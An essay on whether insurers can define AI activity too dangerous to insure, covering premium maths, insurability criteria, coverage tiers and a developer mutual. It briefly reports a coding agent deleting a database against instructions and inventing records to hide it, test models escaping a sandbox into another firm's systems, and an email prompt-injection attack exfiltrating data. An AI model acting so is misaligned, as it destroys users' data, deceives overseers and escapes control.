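# Defining AI activity that is too dangerous to insure, and sharing the definition across legal systems

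## How insurance works and what "uninsurable" means

Under an insurance contract, a firm pays an insurer a fixed sum, the premium, and the insurer pays for certain losses if they happen. Insurers refuse to cover some risks at all, and call these uninsurable. In 2025 and 2026, many insurers began to exclude losses caused by artificial intelligence from ordinary business policies, some using standard clauses from Verisk, a company that drafts policy wording.

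In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself, because it feared large attacks on critical infrastructure. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) recount this episode in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a blueprint for the insurance industry. They expect private insurers to offer almost no cover for the worst outcomes that experts describe, such as bioterrorism or the loss of human control over AI systems.

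If insurers already refuse some AI risks, they might be able to define which AI activity is too dangerous to insure precisely enough for a contract, and courts and regulators in several countries might be able to use the same definition. Whether this would work depends largely on why insurers refuse. An insurer may refuse a risk because the activity is dangerous, but also because it has no data, too little capital, or no legal right to sell the cover.

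### What a premium pays for

An insurer collects premiums from many policyholders and pays the few who suffer losses. In *Some Thoughts on Uncertainty, the Transfer of Knowledge and Insurability* (1984), Baruch Berliner of the Swiss Reinsurance Company described an apparent paradox. He wrote that an insurer's whole business is to take over other people's uncertainty, yet from that uncertainty it must build a company stable enough to meet its obligations with near certainty. The law of large numbers resolves the paradox. When risks are independent of one another, total claims vary less relative to their expected value as the insurer adds policies.

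Suppose 1,000 firms each face a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a given year, and one insurer covers them all. It should expect ten claims, or $10 million. How far a typical year departs from that figure depends on whether the losses come singly or together:

variance of total claims = n × σ² × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the number of policies, σ² is the variance of a single policy (0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, with losses measured in millions of dollars), and ρ is the correlation between any two policies. The standard deviation of total claims, which is the square root of their variance, is about $3.1 million if losses are independent (ρ = 0), $31.6 million with a modest correlation of 0.1, and $99.5 million if all the firms fail together (ρ = 1). Expected claims are $10 million in every case.

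Selling more policies makes an insurer's total claims much more predictable only if losses are independent. With 100,000 such policies, expected claims rise to $1 billion, and if losses are independent, the standard deviation falls from 31% of expected claims to about 3%. If losses have a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation stays at roughly 315% of expected claims, however many more policies the insurer sells.

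An insurer has to hold capital, which is its own money, to cover bad years, and the investors who supply it want a return. In this example, they ask for 8% a year, and the insurer wants enough capital to survive a year three standard deviations worse than expected. Where all the firms can fail at once, it wants enough to cover the full $1 billion.

| Correlation between policies | Capital beyond expected claims | Yearly cost of that capital | Premium per policy, before expenses |
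|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $9.4 million | $0.75 million | about $10,800 |
| 0.1 | $95 million | $7.6 million | about $17,600 |
| 1 | $990 million | $79 million | about $89,200 |

Three standard deviations would not do in the bottom row. Claims there are either nothing or $1 billion, and an insurer with $298 million of capital would end the bad year almost $700 million short. (The rule is rough at a correlation of 0.1 too, since linked losses can produce very bad years more often than the standard deviation suggests.)

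Each firm's own risk is the same in all three rows, but a firm in the bottom row pays nearly nine times its expected loss. Its premiums would total the full $1 million in a little over eleven years, while it should expect the event only once a century, so most firms would rather bear the risk themselves.

*Insurability of Cyber Risk* (Biener, Eling and Wirfs, 2015) divides real premiums into expected losses, a safety loading and the insurer's expenses. The safety loading covers both the swings in losses shown in the table and the chance that the insurer has misjudged the odds. The odds in the example are known to be 1%, but nobody knows the equivalent figure for a new AI system, so insurers charge extra for that uncertainty.

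### Limits, exclusions and reinsurance

Insurers have several ways to reduce their exposure to a risk. A limit caps what they pay. If the insurer in the bottom row pays at most $100,000 per policy, its worst year costs $100 million instead of $1 billion, and each firm that suffers a loss bears the other $900,000. An exclusion removes a stated kind of loss from the cover.

Reinsurance is insurance that insurers buy to pass on part of their own risk. In a common form, the excess-of-loss contract, the first insurer pays small losses and the reinsurer pays large ones. Cutler and Zeckhauser (1999) found this design best when the two parties have different information about the likelihood of a loss, but not when they have different information about its size. A reinsurer can cover AI losses alongside hurricanes and earthquakes, which strike independently, so it needs less additional capital than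 an insurer that covers only AI. Berliner observed that each further round of spreading a risk costs money, and eventually costs more than it saves.

First-party cover pays for the policyholder's own losses, while liability cover pays what the policyholder owes to others. As an example of a first-party loss, Trout and colleagues cite a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a production database, against instructions, and invented about 4,000 records to hide the deletion. Liability can also arise from an AI system's mistakes. Air Canada, for example, had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot made up. A liability insurer therefore has to predict how courts will rule as well as how AI systems will behave, and courts have decided very little about most AI harms.

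### Silent cover and affirmative cover

Insurers wrote most of the policies now in force without AI in mind. A lawyer who files a brief with citations that a chatbot invented may claim on an ordinary professional liability policy, and the insurer may have to pay although it never charged for the risk. Cover of this kind is called silent, because the policy neither names nor excludes AI losses. Under affirmative cover, the insurer names AI losses in the policy and agrees to pay for them.

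The market offers both silent and affirmative cover, alongside outright exclusions. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions and found that insurers treat each risk separately, covering some and excluding others. They relied largely on public material, much of it marketing, so their findings show what insurers claim to cover, not what they would pay. Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents (systems that take actions with little or no human oversight) was under silent cover. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in replacing silent cover with affirmative cover.

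Cyber insurance went through the same stage. After the NotPetya malware of 2017 led to claims on policies that did not mention cyber attacks, the Lloyd's of London market required insurers to state explicitly whether their policies covered cyber losses. An AI exclusion may likewise simply be a way for an insurer to stop providing cover that it never priced.

### Berliner's criteria

In his 1982 book *Limits of Insurability of Risks*, Berliner set out the tests of insurability that insurance economists still use. Biener and colleagues list nine tests, while Leung and colleagues list eight because they leave out legal restrictions. That omission matters a good deal for whether a definition can be shared across legal systems.

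| Criterion | What it requires | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness of loss | Losses are independent and predictable | One fault in a widely used model harms thousands of firms on the same day |
| Maximum possible loss | The insurer can survive the worst event | An attacker uses a model to bring down a power grid |
| Average loss per event | Moderate | An invented refund costs an airline little; a wrongful-death claim may cost a developer millions |
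| Loss exposure | Enough loss events each year to learn from | Chatbots make mistakes daily; an AI-enabled pandemic has no claims history |
| Information asymmetry | Moral hazard and adverse selection are not excessive | A developer knows how its safeguards fared in testing; the insurer sees a questionnaire |
| Premium | Covers the insurer's costs, and buyers can afford it | A small firm that relies on AI cannot pay the surcharge for uncertainty |
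| Cover limits | Buyers find them acceptable | A $50 million limit suits a retailer with a chatbot, not a developer that fears claims in the billions |
| Public policy | The cover fits society's values and does not reward crime | An insurer declines to cover deliberate defamation by deepfake |
| Legal restrictions | The law allows the cover | A developer wants cover for regulatory fines in a country that bars insurers from paying them |

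Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, applied all nine criteria to generative AI for the Geneva Association, a body of insurance chief executives. The criteria they marked as violated under traditional insurance models were all actuarial, meaning they concerned the size, frequency or predictability of losses, or what the insurer can find out about them. The three researchers call their ratings subjective, and the ratings cover the ordinary business use of AI, not the training of the most capable models.

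The randomness criterion covers accumulation risk, the risk that one cause produces claims on many policies at once (the bottom row of the premium table). According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the underlying models for over 80% of business deployments, so a single defect could affect thousands of policyholders. The nearest precedent is the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when one faulty update from a security firm disabled computers across whole industries. They estimate that it cost the United States tens of billions of dollars.

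Biener and colleagues extracted 994 cyber incidents from a database of reported losses between 1971 and 2009, and found that only 16.8% were linked to a loss at another firm. They still counted interrelated losses among the main obstacles to a cyber insurance market, because so many firms run similar systems. A record with few linked losses offers little reassurance about a rare event that could cause losses at all of these firms at once.

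Moral hazard, one of two problems that come under information asymmetry, is the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss. For example, a developer with generous cover might cut short its safety tests. Insurers usually respond by making the policyholder pay the first part of any loss, but this may be backwards for catastrophes. *Insurance and Catastrophes* (Zeckhauser, 1996) argues that where the insured party's own efforts do most to prevent very large losses, even an insurer with infinite resources should leave it with some of the risk when losses are high. The company that trains an AI model is the party most likely to fit that description.

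Adverse selection is the tendency of the riskiest customers to buy the most insurance. If an insurer sets its price for the average customer, careful firms find it too expensive and leave, which raises the average risk of those who remain. Jia and colleagues found a hint of this in a survey of 600 people who make or influence insurance decisions in six countries. Demand for AI cover was higher among firms that used generative AI heavily or had already suffered severe failures with it. An insurer could in principle charge such firms more, but it would need to tell them apart from the others, and firms that look similar may carry different risks. Trout and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted books from models of similar age and ability. The results differed dramatically between companies' models, apparently because their safeguards differed.

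### Three meanings of "uninsurable"

People in the trade use "uninsurable" for at least three conditions, and a risk can meet any one of them without the others.

Sometimes no insurer can price the risk. Insurers set prices using past losses, which quickly become outdated for AI. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can finish unaided doubles roughly every four months, so last year's claims come from less capable systems. A risk that insurers cannot price may still be quite small. For example, nobody can say how often a new scheduling agent will double-book a dentist, but any insurer could afford to cover those losses while it gathers data.

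In other cases the loss is too large to bear. The risk of the 1,000 firms failing together is easy to price, since the odds are exactly 1%, but an insurer would need $1 billion to pay the claims. For the private market as a whole, Trout and colleagues draw the line at about $50 billion and call anything above it a societal-scale risk. They set the line by comparing past events. The CrowdStrike outage falls below it, while the attacks of 11 September 2001 (about $150 billion in 2026 dollars) and the Covid-19 pandemic (about $20 trillion) fall above it. The line is a judgement about how much capital insurers could raise, and more capital would raise it. No amount of capital would make human extinction insurable, because no institution would be left to pay claims and nobody would be left to collect them.

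A risk can also be uninsurable because the law forbids the cover. In some countries, an insurer could not lawfully pay a fine for breaking AI rules, even if the fine were small and easy to price. A related and old doctrine holds that insurance covers accidents and not what the policyholder meant to do. Leung and colleagues apply that doctrine to "AI-washing", the practice of exaggerating what a product's AI can do, which they regard as a familiar problem in a new form.

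None of the three conditions establishes that nobody should carry on the activity. Berliner's criteria leave out the activity's benefits, so they cannot be used to judge whether the danger is worth running. They also depend on the insurer as much as on the risk. Berliner noted that an insurer that chooses its policies and reinsurance well frees capacity and can then take on risks it used to refuse. The activity is no safer as a result. Conversely, a regulator might ban a product that easily satisfies the actuarial criteria, such as one that injures one in a thousand of its users every year, at moderate cost per injury.

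The aftermath of 11 September shows that insurers can refuse to cover an activity without governments deciding that it should stop. Insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which froze large construction projects and grounded commercial aircraft until governments intervened. Governments concluded that someone else had to carry the risk, not that people should stop building towers or flying.

Of the reasons a risk can be uninsurable, public policy and legal restrictions come closest to a moral judgement, but even they concern the insurance contract rather than the insured activity. A state that bars insurers from paying fines wants the fined company to bear the penalty itself, but it may have no objection to that company continuing to build AI. Where an activity is itself a crime, the ban on insuring it follows from the criminal law and adds little to it.

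### What a definition could mark off

A definition of AI activity that is too dangerous to insure must specify whether it covers a model, a way of developing the model, a use, or a kind of loss.

A definition of dangerous models would be based on capabilities, and might cover any model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws unaided, as Mythos Preview could. A definition of dangerous development methods would be based on conduct, such as training an agent without isolating it from the internet, regardless of the agent's capabilities. A definition of dangerous uses might cover the design of pathogens or the control of a power station without human approval. Insurers are more familiar with assessing uses, since they already ask policyholders what they do for a living.

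Most exclusions so far are defined by type of loss. Verisk's clause for general liability policies excludes losses "arising out of" generative AI. Trout and colleagues recommend a narrower exclusion, for losses that begin with a failure at the company supplying the underlying model. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*, the insurance economist Martin Eling also distinguishes between types of loss. He considers operational errors with clear causes and limited costs manageable, and failures that affect many organisations at once much harder to insure.

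Whether a policyholder keeps its cover depends on whether the definition of uninsurable activity applies to models, ways of developing them, uses or losses. Suppose a hospital schedules appointments with a model that could also help someone design a pathogen. If the definition covers models, the hospital loses its cover because of an ability it never uses. If it covers ways of developing models, the hospital's cover depends on what happened in a laboratory it has never seen. If it covers uses, the hospital keeps its cover because it only schedules appointments. If it covers losses, the hospital can claim for scheduling errors but a pandemic caused with the model is uninsured, and the developer can still sell the model to other customers.

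## The case that insurers can draw the line

Insurers have a financial reason to find out which AI activities are too dangerous to cover, and to reassess them when safeguards improve. An insurer has to pay the claims if it covers an activity it should have refused, and loses premiums to a competitor if it refuses one it could have covered.

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes this argument by comparison with cars. Nearly every US state requires car owners to carry liability insurance, so motor insurers pay for much of the harm that cars do, and they fund a research institute to rate cars on crash prevention. The article contrasts this with a proposal for independent verification organisations, private bodies that would certify AI products. Under that proposal, nobody would have to pay if a certified product later hurt someone. Trout and colleagues make a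 similar complaint about existing AI assurance firms. By some estimates, the United Kingdom alone has more than 500 such firms, and few if any hold certification from the national accreditation service.

### How insurers would find the line

The best evidence that insurers can judge a rare danger with little data comes from nuclear power. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report of the time estimated one per 20,000. A country with 100 reactors would expect a serious incident every four years on the insurers' estimate and every 200 years on the government's. Trout and colleagues cite a later study that found the insurers' estimate, unlike the government's, to be of the right order of magnitude.

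Nuclear insurers sent engineers to inspect a small number of plants that changed slowly. Trout and colleagues put the cycle of development, deployment and learning at about 50 years for nuclear plants and eight months for AI agents. They think the shorter cycle could help insurers learn quickly, but it also means that a risk estimate may be out of date before the policy expires.

For ordinary AI losses, insurers would find the line mostly through prices. The blueprint gives a schematic formula:

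premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Suppose a retailer's agent handles 100,000 refund requests a year. In tests, it gets one request in 10,000 wrong, at an average cost of $2,000, so expected losses are $20,000 a year. The insurer multiplies that by 1.2 because the agent pays refunds without human approval, by 1.1 for the sector, and by 1.5 because many of the insurer's other customers rely on the same model. That gives $39,600, and a 10% profit margin brings the premium to $44,000. If the retailer then installs a filter that halves the error rate, the premium falls to $22,000. A retailer willing to pay at most $30,000 would therefore buy cover only after installing the filter.

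The blueprint bases the probability in this formula on tests of the current system because there are few past claims to use. Evaluators measure how often the agent fails at realistic tasks. In red teaming, testers attack it deliberately, which gives the insurer some idea of how bad the worst failure could be. Neither kind of test yields a probability for an AI-enabled pandemic.

Insurers can also redraw the line to exclude more. Trout and colleagues found that their index of known AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while their index of usage grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period, though they consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. Meanwhile, the worst single incidents became more expensive. Pending wrongful-death suits could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. An insurer might reasonably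 respond by offering more cover for routine errors and less for severe ones.

Having money at stake does not guarantee good judgement. In one survey, nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's (the people who decide which risks to accept) thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. Yet in a separate survey, only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Underwriters may have chosen to insure the more careful businesses, but Trout and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap.

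Competition can also weaken insurers' discipline. When capital is plentiful, insurers relax their conditions to win customers, and the losses come later. The blueprint's example is cyber insurance, where insurers might have reduced the ransomware surge of 2020 and 2021 if they had insisted earlier on basic controls such as multi-factor authentication. The blueprint calls for reinsurers and regulators to press insurers to adopt common minimum requirements, rather than relying on competing insurers to set sensible ones on their own.

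### The $50 billion boundary

Trout and colleagues published their blueprint in July 2026. They think insurers could offer large businesses AI cover with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030, compared with at most $50 million in the standalone policies they found on sale. They expect less of the private market as losses grow.

| Size of loss | Private cover that Trout and colleagues expect | Examples |
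|---|---|---|
| Routine | A normal market, if insurers build the tools for it | Invented refunds, deleted databases, leaked customer data |
| Hundreds of millions of dollars up to $50 billion | Limited | An outage on the scale of CrowdStrike |
| Above $50 billion | Virtually none | AI-enabled bioterrorism, loss of human control over AI |

They give two reasons for a boundary in this region, the size of the losses and their correlation. Catastrophes in the low tens of billions would strain private insurers, but larger ones would exceed what they can pay. Because the losses are correlated, a single event may cost an insurer more than all its other claims together. Each new policy then adds more exposure to that event than it adds in premiums, so the insurer becomes less safe as it grows.

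The paper calls its $50 billion boundary a rule of thumb, and nothing in particular happens at that figure. Which losses are counted also matters a great deal. The paper's figure of $150 billion for the attacks of 11 September includes economic activity lost because people were afraid. The deaths account for only $14 billion and the destroyed property for $42 billion, so on that narrower count the attacks cost $56 billion, barely above the boundary. Insured losses may be lower still, because insurers pay only for what their policies cover. A statute or treaty that borrowed the figure would have to specify whether it meant insured losses, direct damage or lost output, and in which countries, since the events used to set it are measured by their cost to the United States.

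A developer seeking cover alone would probably reach the private market's limit much sooner. For nuclear accidents in the United States, conventional insurers cover roughly the first $500 million.

A boundary based on loss size does not by itself identify a dangerous activity. An insurer learns the size of a loss only after it happens, and a model that could help someone design a pathogen may never cause any loss. To refuse the activity in advance, the insurer would need to judge which models or uses could plausibly lead to a loss above $50 billion. The blueprint names scenarios of this kind but has no test for whether a given model could lead to one.

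Below $50 billion, the exclusion Trout and colleagues recommend for failures at model suppliers would draw another line, based on cause. A retailer would still be covered for its own mistakes in setting up its agent, if its logs are good enough to trace the fault.

The law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that worries about the insurability of AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that existing policies already provide silent cover, and they expect affirmative cover to grow as cyber insurance did. If they are right, insurers will cover far more AI activity than their recent exclusions suggest. But cyber insurance is a better guide to everyday losses than to a pandemic, so its growth gives little reason to move the $50 billion boundary.

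### Audited standards as a minimum for cover

Insurers can also refuse a customer because it is careless, even when its possible losses are affordable. Trout and colleagues want technical standards to set a minimum level of safety, below which every insurer would treat a risk as uninsurable. An independent auditor would check the customer against the standards, and the insurer would make certification a condition of cover. If the certificate lapsed, the insurer could have grounds to contest a claim.

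Insurers have drawn a line like this before. In 1894, American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment, which was causing fires. Its mark was voluntary at first, but it became a common test of whether equipment was insurable, and electrical codes later required some products to be approved by such laboratories.

Such a standard is most useful to an insurer if it measures performance. Trout and colleagues compare this to testing how quickly a car stops rather than checking whether it has brakes. They examined how four AI standards deal with hallucinations, or invented outputs. ISO 42001, an international management standard, does not mention hallucinations and only requires firms to define and document how they check their systems. A framework from the US standards agency NIST recommends safeguards but does not require any. STAR for AI, from the Cloud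 Security Alliance, has a general control on invalid outputs. AIUC-1, which is updated quarterly, prescribes specific safeguards and requires the system to pass third-party tests.

AIUC-1 belongs to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which employs Trout and two co-authors. The company also sells up to $50 million of AI liability cover tied to an AIUC-1 audit, according to Leung and colleagues. If insurers required such audits as a minimum for cover, the company could gain customers for both its standard and its insurance.

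The blueprint discloses this conflict. Its many other authors include employees of the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, and the developers OpenAI and Anthropic. They take no position on the merits of AIUC-1 and need not endorse every claim in the blueprint. Trout's views seem to predate his job. Trout (2026) states in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that he finished the underlying research before he joined the company and without its funding.

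A more serious limitation is that AIUC-1 is meant for businesses that deploy AI agents and has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models. Trout and colleagues also leave aside the European Union's code of practice for those companies, because they focus mainly on businesses further down the supply chain. An insurer could use the audited minimum to decide whether a retailer runs its chatbot responsibly, but not whether a developer should be training a model that finds and exploits unknown software flaws.

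### Fifty-five threats and four tiers

Leung and colleagues recorded where insurers have already drawn the line. They published their study in May 2026, revised it in June, and declare no financial interest in any of the insurers they discuss. The study examines 55 threats, taken mostly from catalogues that security specialists use, and 26 insurance items: 14 products that name AI, six ordinary lines such as cyber insurance, and six exclusions or expected exclusions.

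That made 1,430 pairs, each matching a threat with an insurance item. Three people separately coded each pair as affirmative, silent, excluded, or no public position. They discussed disagreements and chose the more cautious code if they still disagreed. AI models helped find sources and check consistency but did not choose the codes.

Insurers had no discernible public position on 969 of the pairs. Of the other 461, the coders marked 243 (53%) as affirmative, 127 (28%) as silent and 91 (20%) as excluded.

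The coders counted a threat as covered if an insurer's product page named it, without seeing the policy, so 53% is an upper bound. They also applied Verisk's exclusion to only three threats, but a court could read "arising out of" generative AI to include many more, so the true share of exclusions may well be higher.

To explain the pattern, Leung and colleagues condensed Berliner's tests into six criteria:

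1. The loss happens by chance.
2. The insurer can assess its probability and size.
3. Losses at different customers are independent.
4. The largest possible loss has a limit.
5. Both sides find the premium acceptable.
6. The loss does not come from an intentional act or from moral hazard.

They then sorted the threats into four tiers.

| Tier | Examples | How the threats fare on the six criteria |
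|---|---|---|
| 1. Affirmatively insured | Invented outputs, copyright infringement | Substantially meet all six |
| 2. Silent | Employees using AI tools without permission; attacks that run up a firm's computing bill | Unclear on assessment and intent |
| 3. Actively excluded | AI-generated drawings and specifications from design firms | No finding, because an exclusion is the insurer's choice |
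| 4. Outside conventional private insurance | The three boundary cases, 4a, 4b and 4c | Under strain on chance, independence or intent |

The entry for tier 3 complicates any attempt to define danger directly from insurers' exclusions, because other insurers cover many of the same threats. Leung and colleagues therefore treat an exclusion as a fact about the market, and look for the limits of insurance only in tier 4.

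The boundary cases in tier 4 differ in who could remove the obstacle, and in case 4a it is the policyholder. This case is the "lethal trifecta", the programmer Simon Willison's term for an agent that can see private data, reads content from untrusted sources, and can communicate with the outside world. An attacker hides instructions in an email, and the agent follows them and sends the private data out. Filters stop about 95% of known attacks, which is too few when an attacker can keep trying, but removing any one of the three abilities prevents the attack. The loss therefore depends more on how the firm set up its agent than on chance, so Leung and colleagues want firms to fix the design before insurers price the remaining risk.

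Case 4b is AI-washing. Better engineering or more capital would make no difference, because the deception is deliberate.

Case 4c is the accumulation risk that arises because many businesses depend on a few foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build on. Leung and colleagues judge that this risk does not meet the criteria on independence, maximum loss and premium. No individual policyholder can prevent such a model from failing, and no product in the study covers the combined losses across insurers. Only insurers acting together, perhaps with capital markets or a government, could take on this risk. Leung and colleagues consider it the only new boundary case, and say that a failure at a model supplier that caused widespread losses without seriously disrupting insurance would be evidence against their view.

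Case 4a is the closest to a definition that insurers could use today. An underwriter can check whether an agent has all three abilities, and the answer would be the same in Paris as in New York. Trout and colleagues mention a very similar "rule of two", under which an agent may have no more than two of three risky permissions. An agent with all three is easy to attack, but most such agents could not cause a catastrophe.

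The study is less informative about societal-scale risks, since its only entry under systemic risk is dependence on foundation models. A companion paper, *Coverage Without Casualties?*, compares the 55 threats with 3,054 publicly documented incidents and finds little relation between insurance cover and how often incidents occur. Insurers claim to cover model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, in seven products, though it had no recorded incidents. They claim to cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat, in only three. Public records probably miss much of the drift, since a model that slowly gets worse rarely makes the news, but the mismatch is still evidence against the idea that insurers follow the danger closely.

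### Eling's manageable and unmanageable risks

Martin Eling's 2026 division of AI risks is simpler. It separates errors that have clear causes and limited costs from failures that affect many organisations at once. On this view, a chatbot that quotes the wrong fare is manageable, but a faulty update to a model that thousands of companies use is not, even if each company loses only a little. The two groups roughly correspond to tier 1 and case 4c.

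Eling also worked on the study in which Jia and colleagues rated generative AI as a whole against Berliner's nine criteria. They found that it failed three and was under strain on five more, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, an article from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Rated as a single risk, generative AI looks close to uninsurable on actuarial grounds, yet many of the individual losses it causes look manageable. A workable definition would have to separate those losses from the rest.

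Conventional labels don't help much with this. *Insights*, by Eling, Jia and Wang, lists cybersecurity, ethical, legal and reputational risks from generative AI, but a legal risk can fall on either side of Eling's division. An insurer can manage one customer's lawsuit over a wrong fare, whereas a court ruling that makes every company liable for its chatbot's advice affects thousands of policies on the same day.

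Some losses fall between the clearly insurable and the clearly uninsurable. Suppose an AI agent destroys one bank's records and nobody can work out why. The cost could be very high, but only one organisation has suffered, so the loss does not accumulate across policies. An insurer might still sell cover with a low limit, and raise the limit once engineers understood the fault.

### A mutual insurer owned by the developers

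In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026), Cristian Trout and Rune Kvist propose that frontier developers insure one another against losses that ordinary insurers will not cover. The developers would do this through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. All three writers work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. They argue that courts are slow and poorly equipped to deal with AI, and that most lawsuits end in settlements that lawyers draft without an expert investigation of what went wrong.

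The mutual would enforce safety standards, organise peer review of incidents and pool money for safety research. Trout and colleagues envisage a not-for-profit body, independent enough of any single member to act as a check on all of them. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist trace American fire mutuals back to one that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick.

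Their closer model is nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators realised they were exposed to large uninsured losses of their own. They created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, backed by a mutual insurer called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Operators have to earn accreditation, engineers from other plants inspect them, and the industry pools its incident data. Safer operators pay lower premiums. AI developers would likewise agree on standards through a shared institute, and engineers from one developer would inspect another's safeguards. The mutual would use their findings to set premiums or refuse cover.

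Outside insurers know much less than the developer about how its safeguards performed and can't close that gap themselves, but inspection by peers would address this problem. A rival's safety engineers would know what to look for, and they would have reason to inspect thoroughly because their own employer would share the cost of a disaster.

Such a mutual would spread risk poorly because it would have so few members. If five developers each had an independent 1% chance of a loss of the same size, the standard deviation of total claims would be about 445% of expected claims, compared with 31% for 1,000 firms with the same odds. The developers' losses might also be correlated, since they use similar methods and face the same attackers. The mutual would need a lot of capital from its members or from outside.

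AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests raising such capital with catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money in advance and earn a high return, but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. According to the article, the bonds would also push developers towards tougher safety standards. Trout and colleagues are more cautious, because investors know far less than developers about the risk, and someone would still have to do the costly work of assessing it. In their plan, governments would provide most of the cover for societal-scale losses, above the layers that insurers, the mutual and bondholders pay for.

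The mutual would come closest to defining an activity as too dangerous to insure when it refused a member. Other developers could decline to share a company's losses if they thought it was training a model nobody could contain, and few people would be better placed to judge. But they would also have an incentive to refuse a competitor in order to hurt it, and to approve risky practices that they followed themselves. A developer they turned away could keep training without insurance unless the law, its investors or its customers required cover.

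## The case that a refusal to insure does not measure danger

Insurers mostly refuse risks they cannot price or afford, and neither reason depends on how badly people get hurt. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, but not a mistake at a model supplier that led to thousands of claims at once.

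Suppose a medical device with a faulty AI component kills 50 patients, and its maker settles with each family for $8 million. The insurers pay $400 million and survive. Now suppose a popular AI model goes offline for a day and 10,000 firms each lose $1 million in sales. Nobody dies, but if the firms are insured against the loss, their insurers owe $10 billion. On Kalinich's account, insurers would rather cover the device than the outage.

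The coverage insurers sell fits this account fairly well. CSIS reproduces an October 2025 chart, adapted from Aon's work, that matches 14 kinds of AI risk with eight lines of business insurance. Insurers excluded 90 of the 112 combinations. Bodily injury from AI defects was among the few risks they still covered, but a firm that lost financial assets needed a separate crime policy, which most firms do not carry. This difference may not last, because Verisk's newer clause lets insurers exclude bodily injury caused by generative AI.

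Governments can also make an activity uninsurable. In 2012 the United States and its European allies used sanctions to cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so the tankers could not unload, and Iran's exports fell sharply, although the ships were no more likely to leak than before. By contrast, when insurers withdrew war cover from the Strait of Hormuz in March 2026, Iran was using missiles, drones and mines against shipping there. CSIS cites both episodes as evidence of insurance's power over trade, but together they also show that a lack of insurance does not always indicate danger.

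### Insurable or not, dangerous or not

If refusals measured danger, insurers would cover the activities in the top row of this table and refuse those in the bottom row.

| | Insurers cover it | Insurers refuse it, or never hear of it |
|---|---|---|
| **Little danger to the public** | A shop's chatbot invents a refund | A shared model goes offline for a day |
| **Serious danger to the public** | A company pays a ransom to criminals who have locked its computers | A developer secretly trains a model that can design pathogens |

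The outage is hard to insure because so many customers lose money at the same time. It could kill someone if a hospital relied on the model in an emergency, but most customers would only lose a day's business. Leung and colleagues judged dependence on shared models hard to insure, and none of the criteria they used measures injuries.

Ransom payments are the reverse case, because an insurer can profit from covering them while the public becomes less safe. Each payment is small by an insurer's standards, and there are enough of them to price. CSIS cites a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers routinely reimbursed ransoms. In doing so, the insurers arguably financed the criminals they were insuring against.

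The secret training run is a hypothetical example, and insurers have not strictly refused to cover it. A developer that hides a project from regulators is unlikely to describe it on an insurance application, so underwriters would probably never consider it and it would be missing from a list of everything insurers have refused.

In a partial precedent from July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped a sealed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI. The finance professor Haran Segram said of the liability that "it sits on nobody's books", according to CSIS. Eleven days before OpenAI admitted its part, Verisk confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents, so its decision to draft them can't have been a response to OpenAI's disclosure.

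Insurers may also refuse to cover a model because its developer, out of caution, has restricted access to it. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, so underwriters could not examine it closely. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that restricted releases and outdated public tests leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". An insurer might therefore refuse a safe model it cannot inspect and cover a riskier one it can.

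### Harm that never enters a premium

A premium starts from the claims an insurer expects to pay:

expected claims = probability of harm × chance of a successful claim × amount the insurer pays

A harm adds to the premium only if somebody survives it, can trace it to the policyholder, and wins in court or settles. Even then, the policy limit and the policyholder's wealth restrict how much of the harm the premium reflects.

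Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. Because the developer cannot lose more than its $10 billion, its own expected loss is only $10 million a year. It has little reason to pay much more than that for insurance. The other $990 million in expected annual harm falls on people outside the contract. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof because it cannot pay the full damages it would owe, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it too little.

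If humanity went extinct, nobody could make a successful insurance claim. The expected claims from extinction are therefore zero, whether its probability is one in a billion or one in ten. An insurer could add extinction to a policy free of charge, as it could an outcome that harms nobody.

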